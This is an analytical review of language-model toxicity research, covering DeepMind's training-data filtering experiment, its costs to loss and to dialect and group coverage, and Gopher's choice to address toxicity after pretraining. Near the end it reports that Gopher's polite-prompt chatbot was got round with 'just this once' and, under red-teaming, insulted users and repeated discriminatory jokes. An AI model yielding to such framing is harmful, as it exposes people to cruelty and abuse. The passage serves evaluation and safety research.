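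The seven texts were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common this error was. The error may also have been specific to the version of Perspective that DeepMind used. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the RealToxicityPrompts prompts with a later version, some of the largest drops in score were for prompts with foreign words and names, or with technical terms such as "Bitcoin".

*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports a different pattern of mistakes on ordinary online comments. Of the comments that Perspective scored much higher than human participants did, 82% contained profanity, as in "Damn cultural colloquialisms being all complicated and stuff". C4's blocklist had already removed much of the swearing from DeepMind's training text, and the Perspective filter removed more. The filtered models therefore had fewer chances to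 trigger this common error, which may be why rarer ones, such as the reaction to "spiciness", became so prominent.

The same study looked at comments that participants found toxic but Perspective scored low. The largest group, 39%, were attacks on people's identity, and another 17% were political. A filter based on Perspective would tend to leave such comments in the training text.

### Prompts in African American English

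Welbl and colleagues also prompted the models with tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' dialect model had rated at least 80% likely to be African American English (AAE) or White-aligned English. For the human study, they collected 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect. The table gives the standard errors of the human averages in brackets.

| Model and measure | AAE prompts | White-aligned prompts |
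|---|---|---|
| Standard model, probability of toxicity (Perspective) | 72% | 59% |
| Filtered at 0.05, probability of toxicity (Perspective) | 22% | 14% |
| Standard model, average human rating | 0.11 (0.04) | 0.10 (0.02) |
| Filtered at 0.05, average human rating | 0.02 (0.03) | 0.04 (0.04) |

According to Perspective, both models wrote toxic text more often after AAE tweets, but the human raters found no such difference. Welbl and colleagues take this disagreement as evidence of the limits of automatic evaluation.

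The data are too imprecise to support that conclusion once the two measures are put on the same scale. Perspective's figures are the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was flagged, while the human figures are averages over continuations. If flagged texts were spread evenly across prompts, the standard model's 72% and 59% would correspond to about 5.0% and 3.5% of continuations, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the two human averages is about 4.5 percentage points, so the raters could easily have missed a gap that small. For the filtered model, the implied gap is even smaller, about 0.4 points.

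A real difference in toxicity between the dialects could come from the prompts rather than from how the model treats African American English (AAE). Perspective scored 27.9% of the AAE tweets used as prompts above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned ones. Some of these scores come from the classifier's bias against the dialect, but if the AAE prompts also contained more offensive words, a model would be more likely to continue them with offensive language.

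Human ratings of African American English (AAE) can be biased too. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people's identities and beliefs influence how toxic they consider the dialect. DeepMind's instructions to raters left out the information about dialect and race that had lowered ratings in Sap and colleagues' experiment. Welbl and colleagues defend this choice by saying that a language model has no identity, so they did not consider it safe for one to use slurs that some groups have reclaimed. Raters unfamiliar with AAE would probably have rated it too harshly and widened any gap between the dialects, so unfamiliarity can't explain why they found none.

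The average human ratings support a real improvement from filtering. They fell by 0.09 after AAE prompts and by 0.06 after White-aligned ones. Neither fall is conclusive by itself, but the average of the two is a little over twice its standard error.

### How much of the improvement raters confirmed

A later study at the chip maker NVIDIA reports the numbers missing from DeepMind's paper, though for different models. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022) adapted DeepMind's rating instructions and applied them to 19 models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters. None had a toxicity filter during pretraining, but the researchers made 14 of them less toxic afterwards, mostly by fine-tuning.

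Each model generated 25 continuations of each of 300 prompts, and only the continuation that Perspective scored highest was kept for each prompt. Five crowdworkers then rated each of the resulting 5,700 texts. The table compares their average ratings with Perspective's average scores for the same kind of worst-case text. DExperts steers a model with two additional language models, one fine-tuned on toxic text and the other on non-toxic text.

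| Model | Human average | Perspective average | Fall in human average | Fall in Perspective average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters, unchanged | 0.44 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned on low-scoring web text | 0.38 | 0.47 | 14% | 18% |
| Fine-tuned on its own low-scoring output | 0.36 | 0.43 | 18% | 25% |
| DExperts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 36% | 46% |
| DExperts and fine-tuning on its own output | 0.25 | 0.27 | 43% | 53% |
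| 530 billion parameters, unchanged | 0.42 | 0.57 | – | – |
| Fine-tuned on low-scoring web text | 0.40 | 0.50 | 5% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned on its own low-scoring output | 0.38 | 0.46 | 10% | 19% |

In all 14 cases, the human average fell by a smaller percentage than Perspective's, as calculated from the published averages. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the raters' percentage fall was about three-quarters to four-fifths of Perspective's. For the largest model, it was half or less. Many of the individual differences are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why all 14 are in the same direction.

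One explanation is that the fine-tuning text was chosen by its Perspective scores, so the models learned to avoid what Perspective rates as toxic more than what people find toxic. Careless rating could produce a similar pattern. A crowdworker who answers at random calls some harmless texts toxic whichever model wrote them, which makes every improvement look smaller.

Wang and colleagues emphasise a correlation of 0.97 between the two sets of averages. That figure compares models, and each average covers 300 texts, so errors on individual texts largely cancel out. It is compatible with the much lower correlations that Welbl and colleagues found for individual texts. Perspective can be good at distinguishing a very toxic model from a mild one even if it is poor at scoring individual sentences.

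Human judgement therefore supports the claim that filtering made DeepMind's models less toxic. If the NVIDIA results carry over to models filtered before training, most of the improvement in Perspective's scores was probably real, but people would have noticed somewhat less improvement than the scores showed. The support is weakest for the lowest scores, since a few false alarms could account for a toxicity probability of 1% or 2%. Welbl and colleagues were unsure whether reducing the scores further would make a difference to human readers.

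## What the filtered models lost

Human raters found DeepMind's filtered models less toxic, but the models also became worse at predicting text. Part of this was intended, because a model that assigns insults a low probability will predict insulting pages badly. But Welbl and colleagues also measured higher losses on harmless pages. Loss increased more for text about women than for text about men, and more for tweets in African American English (AAE) than for those in White-aligned English.

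### Loss on mild and toxic pages

The researchers measured each model's loss on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, and on held-out pages from C4, which they sorted into three bands by Perspective score. For comparison, they trained a smaller model, with 417 million parameters, on C4 without further filtering.

| Model | All C4 pages | Pages below 0.1 | Pages from 0.1 to 0.5 | Pages at 0.5 or more | Wikipedia |
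|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 2.37 | 2.30 | 2.43 | 2.62 | 2.87 |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 2.42 | 2.33 | 2.49 | 3.16 | 2.93 |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 2.48 | 2.32 | 2.59 | 3.28 | 2.97 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 2.66 | 2.47 | 2.80 | 3.52 | 3.14 |
| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 2.62 | 2.55 | 2.68 | 2.91 | 3.19 |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the standard model's loss on C4 as 2.40, without explaining the difference.)

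With the strictest filter, loss rose by 0.17, or 7%, on the least toxic pages and by 0.90, or 34%, on the most toxic. Because loss is a logarithm, these percentages understate the change. The typical probability the model assigned to the correct token fell from 10.0% to 8.5% on the least toxic pages and from 7.3% to 3.0% on the most toxic.

The large increase on toxic pages hardly affects the average because only 0.6% of C4's documents score 0.5 or more. Judging by the document counts, about 60% of the overall increase came from the middle band. Two-thirds of the documents in that band score between 0.1 and 0.2, a range in which Perspective's scores are a very poor guide to whether a text is toxic. Most of the increase therefore came from pages that few people would want to remove.

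Averaged over C4, the most strictly filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters. The small model was worse than the standard model by a similar amount in every toxicity band, with a loss 0.25 higher in each of the lower bands and 0.29 higher in the top one. The filtered model did better than the small one on the mildest pages and on Wikipedia, but much worse on toxic pages.

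The mildest filter raised loss on toxic pages by 0.54, which is 60% of the strictest filter's 0.90 increase, but raised loss on the least toxic pages by only 0.03.

### Less text or different text

Filtering C4 makes it smaller and changes its mixture of pages, and either change could raise a model's loss. A control for size would be a model trained on a random sample of C4 with the same number of documents as the filtered corpus. If that model had matched the standard model's loss, the filtered model's higher loss would have come from the kind of text removed. Welbl and colleagues did not train such a model, so nobody can say with certainty how much of the increase each change caused.

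Their own results suggest that the kind of text removed mattered more than the amount. The filter at 0.1 removed 43% of C4's documents but kept every page scoring below 0.1. The resulting model's loss rose by only 0.02 on such pages, compared with 0.16 in the middle band and 0.66 in the top band. A general shortage of text would probably have raised the loss on mild pages as well.

The strictest filter raised loss on the mildest pages by 0.17, but the smaller corpus may not explain the whole increase. About 63% of the documents in that band score between 0.05 and 0.1, and the strictest filter removed documents like these too. The paper does not report loss separately for pages scoring below 0.05, which would have been the fairest test of how much the smaller corpus alone raised loss.

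Every model trained for the same number of steps, so a smaller corpus was repeated more often. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of repetition using random subsets of C4. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times over on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens.

DeepMind's smallest corpus probably held about 33 billion tokens, if its documents were of average length. The paper does not give the length of the training sequences, but at 1,024 tokens each, the model would have gone through the corpus fewer than three times. A 0.5% increase from repetition would add about 0.01 to the standard model's loss, far less than the actual increase of 0.29. The comparison is inexact because the models differ in size and design, but repetition is unlikely to explain more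 than a small part of the increase.

The text a filter removes may help a model predict the text that remains. DeepMind trained one model only on pages with toxicity scores below 0.1. The standard model spent much of its training on other pages, but it still predicted pages below 0.1 slightly better than the filtered model did. The difference was 0.02, which could easily be chance.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) provides better evidence for this effect. The researchers trained models on a 670-million-token sample of web text and on five filtered versions of it. After many passes over the sample, models with at least 330 million parameters reached a lower loss with the unfiltered text, even on educational text. With less training, the filtered versions did better. The filters selected for language and quality, not toxicity. DeepMind trained its models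 with few passes over their text, so they were probably closer to the conditions in which filtering helps.

### Predicting the last word of a story

The researchers also tested the models on LAMBADA, the test Ngo and colleagues had used, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage from a novel. In one passage, a couple discuss an unplanned pregnancy and their fear of losing the baby, and the missing word is "miscarriage". Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (*The LAMBADA dataset*, 2016) kept only passages whose last word two people guessed from the whole passage and up to ten others failed to guess from the final sentence alone. The answer appears earlier in more than 80% of the passages, so a model does well if it keeps track of the people and things in the story.

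| Model | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard model | 50.1% |
| Filtered at 0.2 | 48.5% |
| Filtered at 0.1 | 43.9% |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 34.9% |
| Unfiltered, 417 million parameters | 41.9% |

The mildest filter's drop of 1.6 points could be chance, since the test has only 5,153 passages, but the larger drops could not come from the choice of passages alone. The strictest filter did more damage on LAMBADA than you would expect from the losses. Its model had almost the same average loss on C4 as the small unfiltered model but scored seven points lower on LAMBADA. Welbl and colleagues nonetheless present the LAMBADA results as confirming the trend in the losses.

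A likely reason is that Perspective gives fiction high scores. *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) used it to score an NVIDIA training corpus in 2,000-token passages. In BookCorpus2, an expanded version of the novel collection LAMBADA comes from, 18% of passages scored 0.5 or more. The share was 4% for the whole corpus and less than 1% for Wikipedia.

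Novels contain quarrels, threats and sex, and their characters swear. A filter with a threshold of 0.05 would have removed most of the fiction from DeepMind's training text, including harmless passages on the same pages as a quarrel. This would explain why the filtered model beat the small model on Wikipedia and lost to it on stories. DeepMind did not measure how much fiction each filter removed, so the explanation is untested.

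### Fluency and the detection of toxicity

The human raters who judged toxicity also said whether each continuation was grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt in topic and style. They could answer "yes", "somewhat" or "no".

| Model or method | Comprehensible | Consistent | Grammatical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Filtered at 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
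| Filtered at 0.05, output filtering | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Standard model, PPLM | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

The differences are tiny, and the averages are so close to 1 that the questions could not have shown much improvement. PPLM's higher score for consistency is also inflated, because the researchers discarded its most repetitive texts before the raters saw any.

These ratings are compatible with the higher losses. Raters saw only the texts a model produced, whereas loss also measures how well it predicts texts it would rarely produce. A model that writes good sentences about fewer subjects can therefore be rated well and still have a higher loss. The paper prints three continuations by the most strictly filtered model beside the standard model's continuations of the same prompts. Two of the filtered model's texts turn to blogs, and the third, after a prompt about "the 99%", describes Apple's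 software for developers. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the model changed the subject.

Filtering also made the model's internal representations less useful for recognising toxicity. The researchers trained PPLM's small toxicity classifier once on the standard model and once on the most strictly filtered model, then compared the F1 scores:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

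F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's flags that are correct, with recall, the share of toxic comments that it flags. F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Welbl and colleagues call this a modest drop but warn that it could weaken methods in which a model checks its own output for toxicity. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found the same trade-off in later experiments, in which heavily filtered models were the worst at identifying toxic text.

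A milder filter does not always have this effect. When Prabhumoye and colleagues removed the 4% of passages scoring 0.5 or more and replaced them with other text, their models became 2.5% better on average at detecting offensive language. When they removed 2.5% of whole documents and replaced nothing, detection became 8% worse. They attribute the improvement partly to keeping the amount of text constant. But a 2.5% cut is very small, and the second comparison involved only one pair of models, so chance may account for much of the difference.

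### Text about women and ethnic groups

To find out whether filtering harmed some subjects more than others, Welbl and colleagues calculated a loss gap for each set of texts:

Loss gap = filtered model's loss − standard model's loss on the same texts

Subtracting the standard model's loss adjusts for some texts being harder than others for any model to predict. A gap of 0.1 means perplexity rose by about 11%, whatever the starting point.

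The texts about identity groups came from a collection of Wikipedia sentences described in *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021). The collection has 3,204 sentences about male and female actors and 7,657 about Americans of four ethnic groups. *BOLD* limits the gender comparison to actors so that differences between men's and women's occupations don't distort it. It doesn't limit the ethnic groups to one occupation, so the sentences about them may differ in subject as well as in whom they describe.

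The paper shows the loss gaps in a chart but doesn't list their values. It does list some of the standard model's starting losses. A dash marks a loss the paper does not give.

| Texts | Standard model's loss | Size of the loss gap |
|---|---|---|
| Female actors | 3.414 | Larger than for male actors |
| Male actors | 3.412 | Smaller than for female actors |
| Hispanic Americans | 3.46 | Largest of the four ethnic groups |
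| Asian Americans | – | Second largest |
| African Americans | – | Third largest |
| European Americans | 3.68 | Smallest |

Loss rose for every group, and more with stricter filters. At every threshold, the gap was larger for female actors than for male actors, and the gap for Hispanic Americans was the largest of the four. A separate model was trained for each threshold, so this consistent pattern is less likely to be due to chance in training.

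The standard model predicted sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, so filtering created a difference between them. The standard model predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better than those about European Americans, by 0.22, and filtering at least reduced that advantage. Unless the two loss gaps differed by more than 0.22, the filtered model still predicted sentences about Hispanic Americans better.

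The experiment does not explain the order of the groups. Perspective may have given higher toxicity scores to text with unfamiliar names, since some of the largest corrections in its later version were for texts with foreign words and names. If so, the filter would have removed more pages containing Spanish and Asian names. For gender, Stranisci and Hardmeier found almost no difference in how often Perspective flagged mentions of Western men and women, but they used a threshold of 0.8. DeepMind's thresholds were low enough to include differences that 0.8 would miss.

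### Tweets in African American English

For dialect, Welbl and colleagues measured loss on 10,000 tweets from the same AAE and White-aligned sets that had supplied their prompts. The standard model's loss was already 5.53 on the AAE tweets and 4.77 on the White-aligned ones, so its perplexity was about 2.1 times as high on AAE. They think the likely cause is that AAE makes up only 0.07% of C4 documents. Spelling probably contributes too. Blodgett and colleagues found that a large dictionary lacked 79% of the words most strongly associated with Black neighbourhoods, compared with 58% of those associated with white ones.

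Filtering widened the difference in loss between African American English (AAE) and White-aligned English, raising loss more for AAE at every threshold. This matches what Xu and colleagues found when they detoxified GPT-2.

Perspective's scores may explain how this happened. The AAE tweets averaged 0.36 and the White-aligned tweets 0.26. Both averages are above the mildest filter's threshold of 0.2, so even that filter would remove a page that scored like a typical tweet in either dialect, but it would remove AAE more often.

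Some of the difference between the dialects could come from offensive words in the tweets. Perspective flagged AAE tweets at nearly twice the rate of White-aligned ones, and filtering raises loss most on text with high scores. If filtering affected tweets as it affects C4 pages, this alone would add about 0.07 to 0.09 to the loss gap for AAE. That part of the difference would still matter, because some of the high scores are errors about the dialect. Offensive content is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Xu and colleagues' tests used non-toxic tweets paired by meaning.

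DeepMind measured only how well the models predicted these texts. It did not test whether filtering made the models worse at answering questions or summarising messages written in AAE, which would matter more to users.

### How a small loss gap can hide a large bias

A large loss gap is evidence that filtering has harmed a model's coverage of a subject or dialect, but a small one is not evidence that it hasn't. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a simple kind of output filtering:

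1. The language model generates a text *x*, with probability *p*(*x*).
2. If the classifier approves the text, the program returns it.
3. If the classifier objects, the program still returns the text with a small probability *ε*, the minimum acceptance rate. Otherwise it starts again.

Let *c*(*x*) be the probability of accepting *x*, which is either 1 or *ε*, and let *Z* be the average acceptance rate over everything the model generates. In any one attempt, the chance of generating *x* and accepting it is *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*). The program makes another attempt with probability 1 − *Z*, so the total probability of returning *x* is

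*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*) × [1 + (1 − *Z*) + (1 − *Z*)<sup>2</sup> + …] = *p*(*x*)*c*(*x*) ÷ *Z*

Since *Z* is at most 1 and *c*(*x*) is at least *ε*, it follows that

*q*(*x*) ≥ *ε* *p*(*x*)

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides and dividing by *n*, the number of tokens in the text, gives the limit on the loss per token:

−ln *q*(*x*) ÷ *n* ≤ −ln *p*(*x*) ÷ *n* + (−ln *ε*) ÷ *n*

Output filtering can therefore raise the loss per token on a text of *n* tokens by at most −ln(*ε*) ÷ *n*, however biased the classifier is. When *ε* is 10<sup>−8</sup>, −ln(*ε*) is 18.4, so the limit for a text of 100 tokens is 0.18.

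| Length of text | Largest increase with *ε* = 10<sup>−4</sup> | Largest increase with *ε* = 10<sup>−8</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 100 tokens | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 430 tokens (average C4 page) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 1,400 tokens | 0.007 | 0.013 |

Suppose a classifier flags every text that mentions an actress, and 1% of the unfiltered model's texts would mention one. With *ε* at 10<sup>−8</sup>, about one in ten billion of the filtered program's texts would. Yet its loss on a 100-token passage about an actress would rise by at most 0.18 per token, about as much as the strictest training-set filter raised loss on the mildest C4 pages. The penalty applies once to the whole text, so it adds less per token to longer texts.

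*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) makes a similar argument about images. If a program produces random noise 99% of the time and uses an excellent model for the rest, its total loss on an image is at most 4.61 (ln 100) higher than the excellent model's. Differences in loss between image models can run into the thousands, so the program would still score very well.

DeepMind also calculated upper limits on the loss gaps that output filtering would cause on the Wikipedia sentences. The first row is for generating four texts and keeping the one with the lowest toxicity score. The other rows are for the procedure above, with *ε* at 10<sup>−8</sup> and two rejection thresholds.

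| Output filter | Male actors | Female actors | Asian Americans | African Americans | European Americans | Hispanic Americans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Threshold of 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Threshold of 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

At the lowest threshold, the filter may reject sentences about some groups much more often than others, even though the figures look similar across groups. If every sentence had 30 tokens, rejection would add 0.61 to a sentence's loss per token. The average increase of 0.30 for sentences about Hispanic Americans would then mean that the filter rejected about 49% of them, and the average increase of 0.21 for sentences about European Americans would mean that it rejected about 34%.

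The proof does not directly cover training-set filtering, which removes documents outright. Removal corresponds to an *ε* of zero, for which the formula sets no limit. In practice, a model trained on filtered text still assigns some probability to the kinds of text that are missing, because they share most of their words and grammar with the text that remains.

Welbl and colleagues argue that the same caution applies anyway. If a model reproduced C4 perfectly, filtering its output would yield the same kind of text as filtering C4. A second model that learned perfectly from the filtered output would have the output filter's small loss gap and all of its bias. Real training is less exact, so we cannot tell from the loss gaps of DeepMind's filtered models how rarely those models would write about a group unprompted.

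## Gopher: toxicity measured but not filtered out

In December 2021, three months after Welbl and colleagues reported what their filtered models had lost, DeepMind described Gopher, a language model whose training text it had not filtered for toxicity. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, 200 times as many as the standard model. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) explain in *Scaling Language Models* that they considered removing toxic text but decided against it because filtering can introduce new biases. Instead, they measured toxicity in the training text and in the output of six models of different sizes. They argue that many harms, including toxic language, may be easier to deal with after pretraining.

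### What DeepMind removed from the training text

Gopher's corpus, MassiveText, contains 2.35 billion documents from six sources. DeepMind trained the model on 300 billion tokens, about an eighth of the corpus. To choose the mixture of sources, the researchers trained models on seven candidate mixtures and compared their losses on four test sets, none of which measures toxicity.

| Part of MassiveText | Share of training text | Filter for offensive material |
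|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 48% | SafeSearch |
| Books | 27% | None reported |
| C4 | 10% | The blocklist Google used when building C4 |
| News | 10% | None reported |
| GitHub (computer code) | 3% | None reported |
| Wikipedia | 2% | None reported |

Rae and colleagues preferred SafeSearch, Google's filter for explicit pages, to a word list, citing Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4. But a tenth of Gopher's training text came from C4, which had already been filtered with a word list. Rae and colleagues also don't report how many pages SafeSearch removed, or whether it made fewer mistakes than a word list on pages about topics such as same-sex marriage.

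Concern about dialects also led the team to select web pages by simple rules instead of a classifier trained on Wikipedia. For example, a page had to contain between 50 and 100,000 words and at least two of eight very common English words, such as "the" and "with". Simple rules can still treat dialects unequally. One removes pages in which more than 30% of the lines are duplicates, and this could exclude many song lyrics, which supply a noticeable part of the African American English (AAE) in web corpora.

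These steps left racist and sexist text in the corpus, as DeepMind acknowledges in its documentation. To find out how much toxic text remained, the researchers used Perspective to score passages of up to 100 tokens, sampled in the same proportions as the training text. The average score was 0.10, and 0.8% of passages scored above 0.5, equivalent to about 2.4 billion of Gopher's 300 billion training tokens. Books and code scored highest, but the scores for code mean little because Jigsaw built Perspective for comments.

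When the team scored whole documents, 0.6% scored 0.5 or more. This was the same share as in C4 and far below the 4.3% in GPT-2's training text, even though the blocklist had covered only a small part of MassiveText. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore have removed little. The strictest threshold in Welbl and colleagues' experiment, 0.05, would have removed more than half of the passages, because the median passage scored 0.07.

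### Gopher and the filtering experiment

Seven of the ten researchers behind the filtering experiment also worked on Gopher, but DeepMind used none of the filtered corpora for that model. The experiment therefore does not show how DeepMind prepared text for its large models.

DeepMind also trained Gopher in November and December 2020, before either of the papers it cites on the biases of filtering came out. Dodge and colleagues' audit appeared in April 2021 and the filtering experiment in September. The two citations are therefore better evidence of how DeepMind later defended its decision than of its reasons at the time. However, Gehman and colleagues had already warned of such biases in 2020, and the Gopher team may have known about their colleagues' early results from the filtering experiment.

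DeepMind said that Gopher was mainly for research and that it would not release the model publicly. It warned against using the model in applications without further safety work.

Leaving toxic text in training data was common at the time. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* lists 17 well-known language models, from BERT to LLaMA, and reports a toxicity filter for only four of them. Three (T5, Chinchilla and BLOOM) used simple rules, such as T5's blocklist. The fourth, Google's dialogue model LaMDA, used a classifier.

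### Toxicity and model size

Rae and colleagues tested their six models on a tenth of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each. They also tested GPT-2 and a model trained only on C4. The table gives the probability of toxicity, with the expected maximum toxicity in brackets.

| Model | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
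| GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | 42% (0.48) | 48% (0.50) | 92% (0.77) |
| C4 only, 1.4 billion | 12% (0.30) | 37% (0.43) | 87% (0.70) |
| MassiveText, 44 million | 20% (0.36) | 37% (0.43) | 85% (0.70) |
| MassiveText, 117 million | 20% (0.36) | 41% (0.45) | 88% (0.73) |
| MassiveText, 417 million | 20% (0.37) | 44% (0.47) | 90% (0.76) |
| MassiveText, 1.4 billion | 19% (0.36) | 44% (0.47) | 91% (0.76) |
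| MassiveText, 7.1 billion | 13% (0.30) | 36% (0.42) | 87% (0.75) |
| Gopher, 280 billion | 15% (0.33) | 38% (0.43) | 89% (0.75) |

Without a prompt, larger models were no more toxic than small ones, and the two largest scored lowest of the six. Gopher's unprompted text was also less toxic than its training text, with 0.4% of passages scoring above 0.5 compared with 0.8%. The 0.4% does not quite fit the 15% in the table, because unprompted texts are independent draws from the model, and at that rate a set of 25 should contain at least one flagged text about 10% of the time. Rae and colleagues do not explain the difference, but neither figure suggests that the model amplified the toxicity of its corpus.

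The researchers grouped the prompts by toxicity score and averaged the scores of the continuations in each group. Larger models continued toxic prompts with more toxic text, up to about 7.1 billion parameters, where the increase levelled off. A larger model is better at continuing a text in the way it began, including when the text is toxic. For example, one prompt called a politician a racist and a sexist. The 44-million-parameter model produced a muddled passage about an election campaign, which scored 0.10, while the 1.4-billion-parameter model added more insults and scored 0.59. At every model size, however, continuations scored lower on average than their prompts.

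The table hardly shows this trend because even the smallest model produced flagged text for 85% of toxic prompts, so a worst-of-25 score had little room to rise.

Training text also affected toxicity. Without a prompt and on non-toxic prompts, the C4 model's probability of toxicity was seven points lower than that of the MassiveText model of the same size. On toxic prompts, it was four points lower. The C4 model's figures are within one percentage point of those Welbl and colleagues published for their standard model on long continuations, so the two may be the same model.

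Rae and colleagues write that the C4 model scored lower than every model trained on MassiveText. This is true for the probability of toxicity without a prompt, but not for every score in the table. The 44-million-parameter model scored slightly lower than the C4 model on toxic prompts, as did the 7.1-billion-parameter model on non-toxic ones, and several other scores are tied.

They also conclude that the choice of training text probably matters more than size. GPT-2's high scores support this, although GPT-2 differs from the other models in more than its text. The comparison between C4 and MassiveText is weaker evidence, because the gap between the two 1.4-billion-parameter models is no larger than the spread among the six MassiveText models. The blocklist may explain the C4 model's lower scores, but C4 also lacks a separate collection of books, which were among the highest-scoring parts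 of MassiveText.

### Recognising toxic comments

DeepMind also tested whether the models could identify toxic text. The researchers showed each model a few labelled examples from Civil Comments, followed by a new comment, and asked whether the new comment was rude, hateful or disrespectful. They compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no".

The models were scored by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random toxic comment as more toxic than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the smaller models scored about that or lower. With 20 examples, Gopher reached about 0.76, a large improvement but still well below classifiers trained for the task. Perspective's published figure is 0.97, though not necessarily on the same comments.

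Gopher had some of the same biases as those classifiers. It was poor at telling harmless comments about Muslims from toxic comments on other subjects, and tended to mark the harmless ones as toxic. It tended to mark comments about atheists as not toxic. Training on text that had not been filtered for toxicity therefore did not make the model's toxicity classifications unbiased.

### The dialect gap

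To compare dialects, the team measured perplexity on tweets collected by Blodgett and colleagues. Every model had a higher perplexity on the African American English tweets than on the White-aligned ones. Perplexity fell at roughly the same rate for both dialects as models grew from 44 million to 280 billion parameters, so the ratio between the two perplexities, and therefore the difference in loss, stayed about the same.

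Leaving toxic text in the training data does not by itself prevent a gap between the dialects. Welbl and colleagues found that filtering widens the gap, but Gopher had one without a toxicity filter. The shortage of AAE in web text is a more likely cause, and a developer would have to correct it by collecting more AAE text. Rae and colleagues list poor performance for some languages and social groups among the problems that developers can tackle during pretraining.

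### A polite prompt

The Gopher paper contains one test of a correction made after training. DeepMind turned the model into a chatbot without changing its parameters, by putting about 800 tokens of text before each conversation. The text described an assistant built to be "respectful, polite and inclusive" and included a sample conversation in which it behaved that way.

Rae and colleagues then took 2,000 questions from RealToxicityPrompts, 500 from each quarter of the toxicity scale, and collected 25 replies to each. With the polite prompt, toxicity no longer rose with model size. It fell slightly from 117 million parameters upwards, except on the most toxic questions. They suggest that larger models may be better at following the description in the prompt, and add that researchers at Anthropic had found the same effect with other models and another toxicity classifier.

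The politeness instruction may not account for all of the improvement. In the original test the model finishes someone else's sentence, whereas in the chatbot test it replies to a question, and a reply need not continue an insult. Testing a conversation prompt without the polite description would have separated the two effects.

The correction was also easy to get around. In one published conversation, a user asks how to make someone's life hell, and the chatbot ends up recommending a psychologist. In another, the user adds to the same request that it is all right "just this once", and the chatbot suggests two cruel schemes. In a parallel study, DeepMind researchers had Gopher write questions designed to provoke the chatbot, which then insulted the user and repeated discriminatory jokes from its training text. A low average score on a fixed set of questions is therefore weak evidence of how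 a chatbot will respond to someone trying to provoke it.

### The case for acting after pretraining

Rae and colleagues give three reasons for dealing with many harms after pretraining. One is speed. Training Gopher took 920 hours on 4,096 specialised chips, so correcting a badly chosen filter would have meant repeating more than five weeks of computation. A developer can change a prompt or an output filter much faster when someone finds a mistake or when views about acceptable language change. Rae and colleagues give the example of accidentally removing text by or about marginalised groups, a mistake that would be slow to correct in pretraining.

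Another reason is that the right behaviour depends on the application, and developers usually pretrain a large model before they know all its uses. A chatbot should avoid abuse, but a translation program may need to reproduce it, because softening a threat would make the translation inaccurate.

Finally, a developer may want to use one model both to write text without insults and to recognise insults in other text. The developer can fine-tune a separate copy for each job, but filtering the pretraining text affects both copies. As evidence, the paper cites the lower score of the toxicity classifier that Welbl and colleagues built on their most strictly filtered model. It also points out that within the Gopher family, the models that recognised toxic text best also responded most toxically to toxic prompts. This second observation cannot show that exposure to toxic text makes a model good at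 detecting it, because all six models had the same training text and larger models are better at most tasks. In 2021, the argument also applied more to future models than to existing ones, since an ordinary classifier was much better than Gopher at detecting toxic text.

The filtering experiment only partly supports addressing toxicity later, because output filtering did not beat the strictest training-set filter in every test, and using both gave the lowest scores. The experiment also does not justify rejecting every filter, because it tested no threshold milder than 0.2, and a filter at 0.5 would have removed less than 1% of Gopher's documents.

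Rae and colleagues acknowledge that "any particular claim that a harm is best mitigated downstream is empirical". If a correction fails in practice, the problem stays in the model until the developer trains another one. They give reasons to expect later correction to work, but they tried only the polite prompt and did not compare ways of reducing toxicity.

### The case for filtering early

The argument for waiting is strongest when the developer controls how people use the model, as DeepMind did with Gopher. If a company publishes a model's parameters, anyone can run the model without the output filter or the polite prompt, and can train it further.

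Corrections made by fine-tuning may not last either. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, cite evidence that such corrections often affect only the first few tokens of a reply, and that further training on harmless material can undo them. A user could therefore remove the safeguard by accident, but this would not expose unwanted material that the model had never learned.

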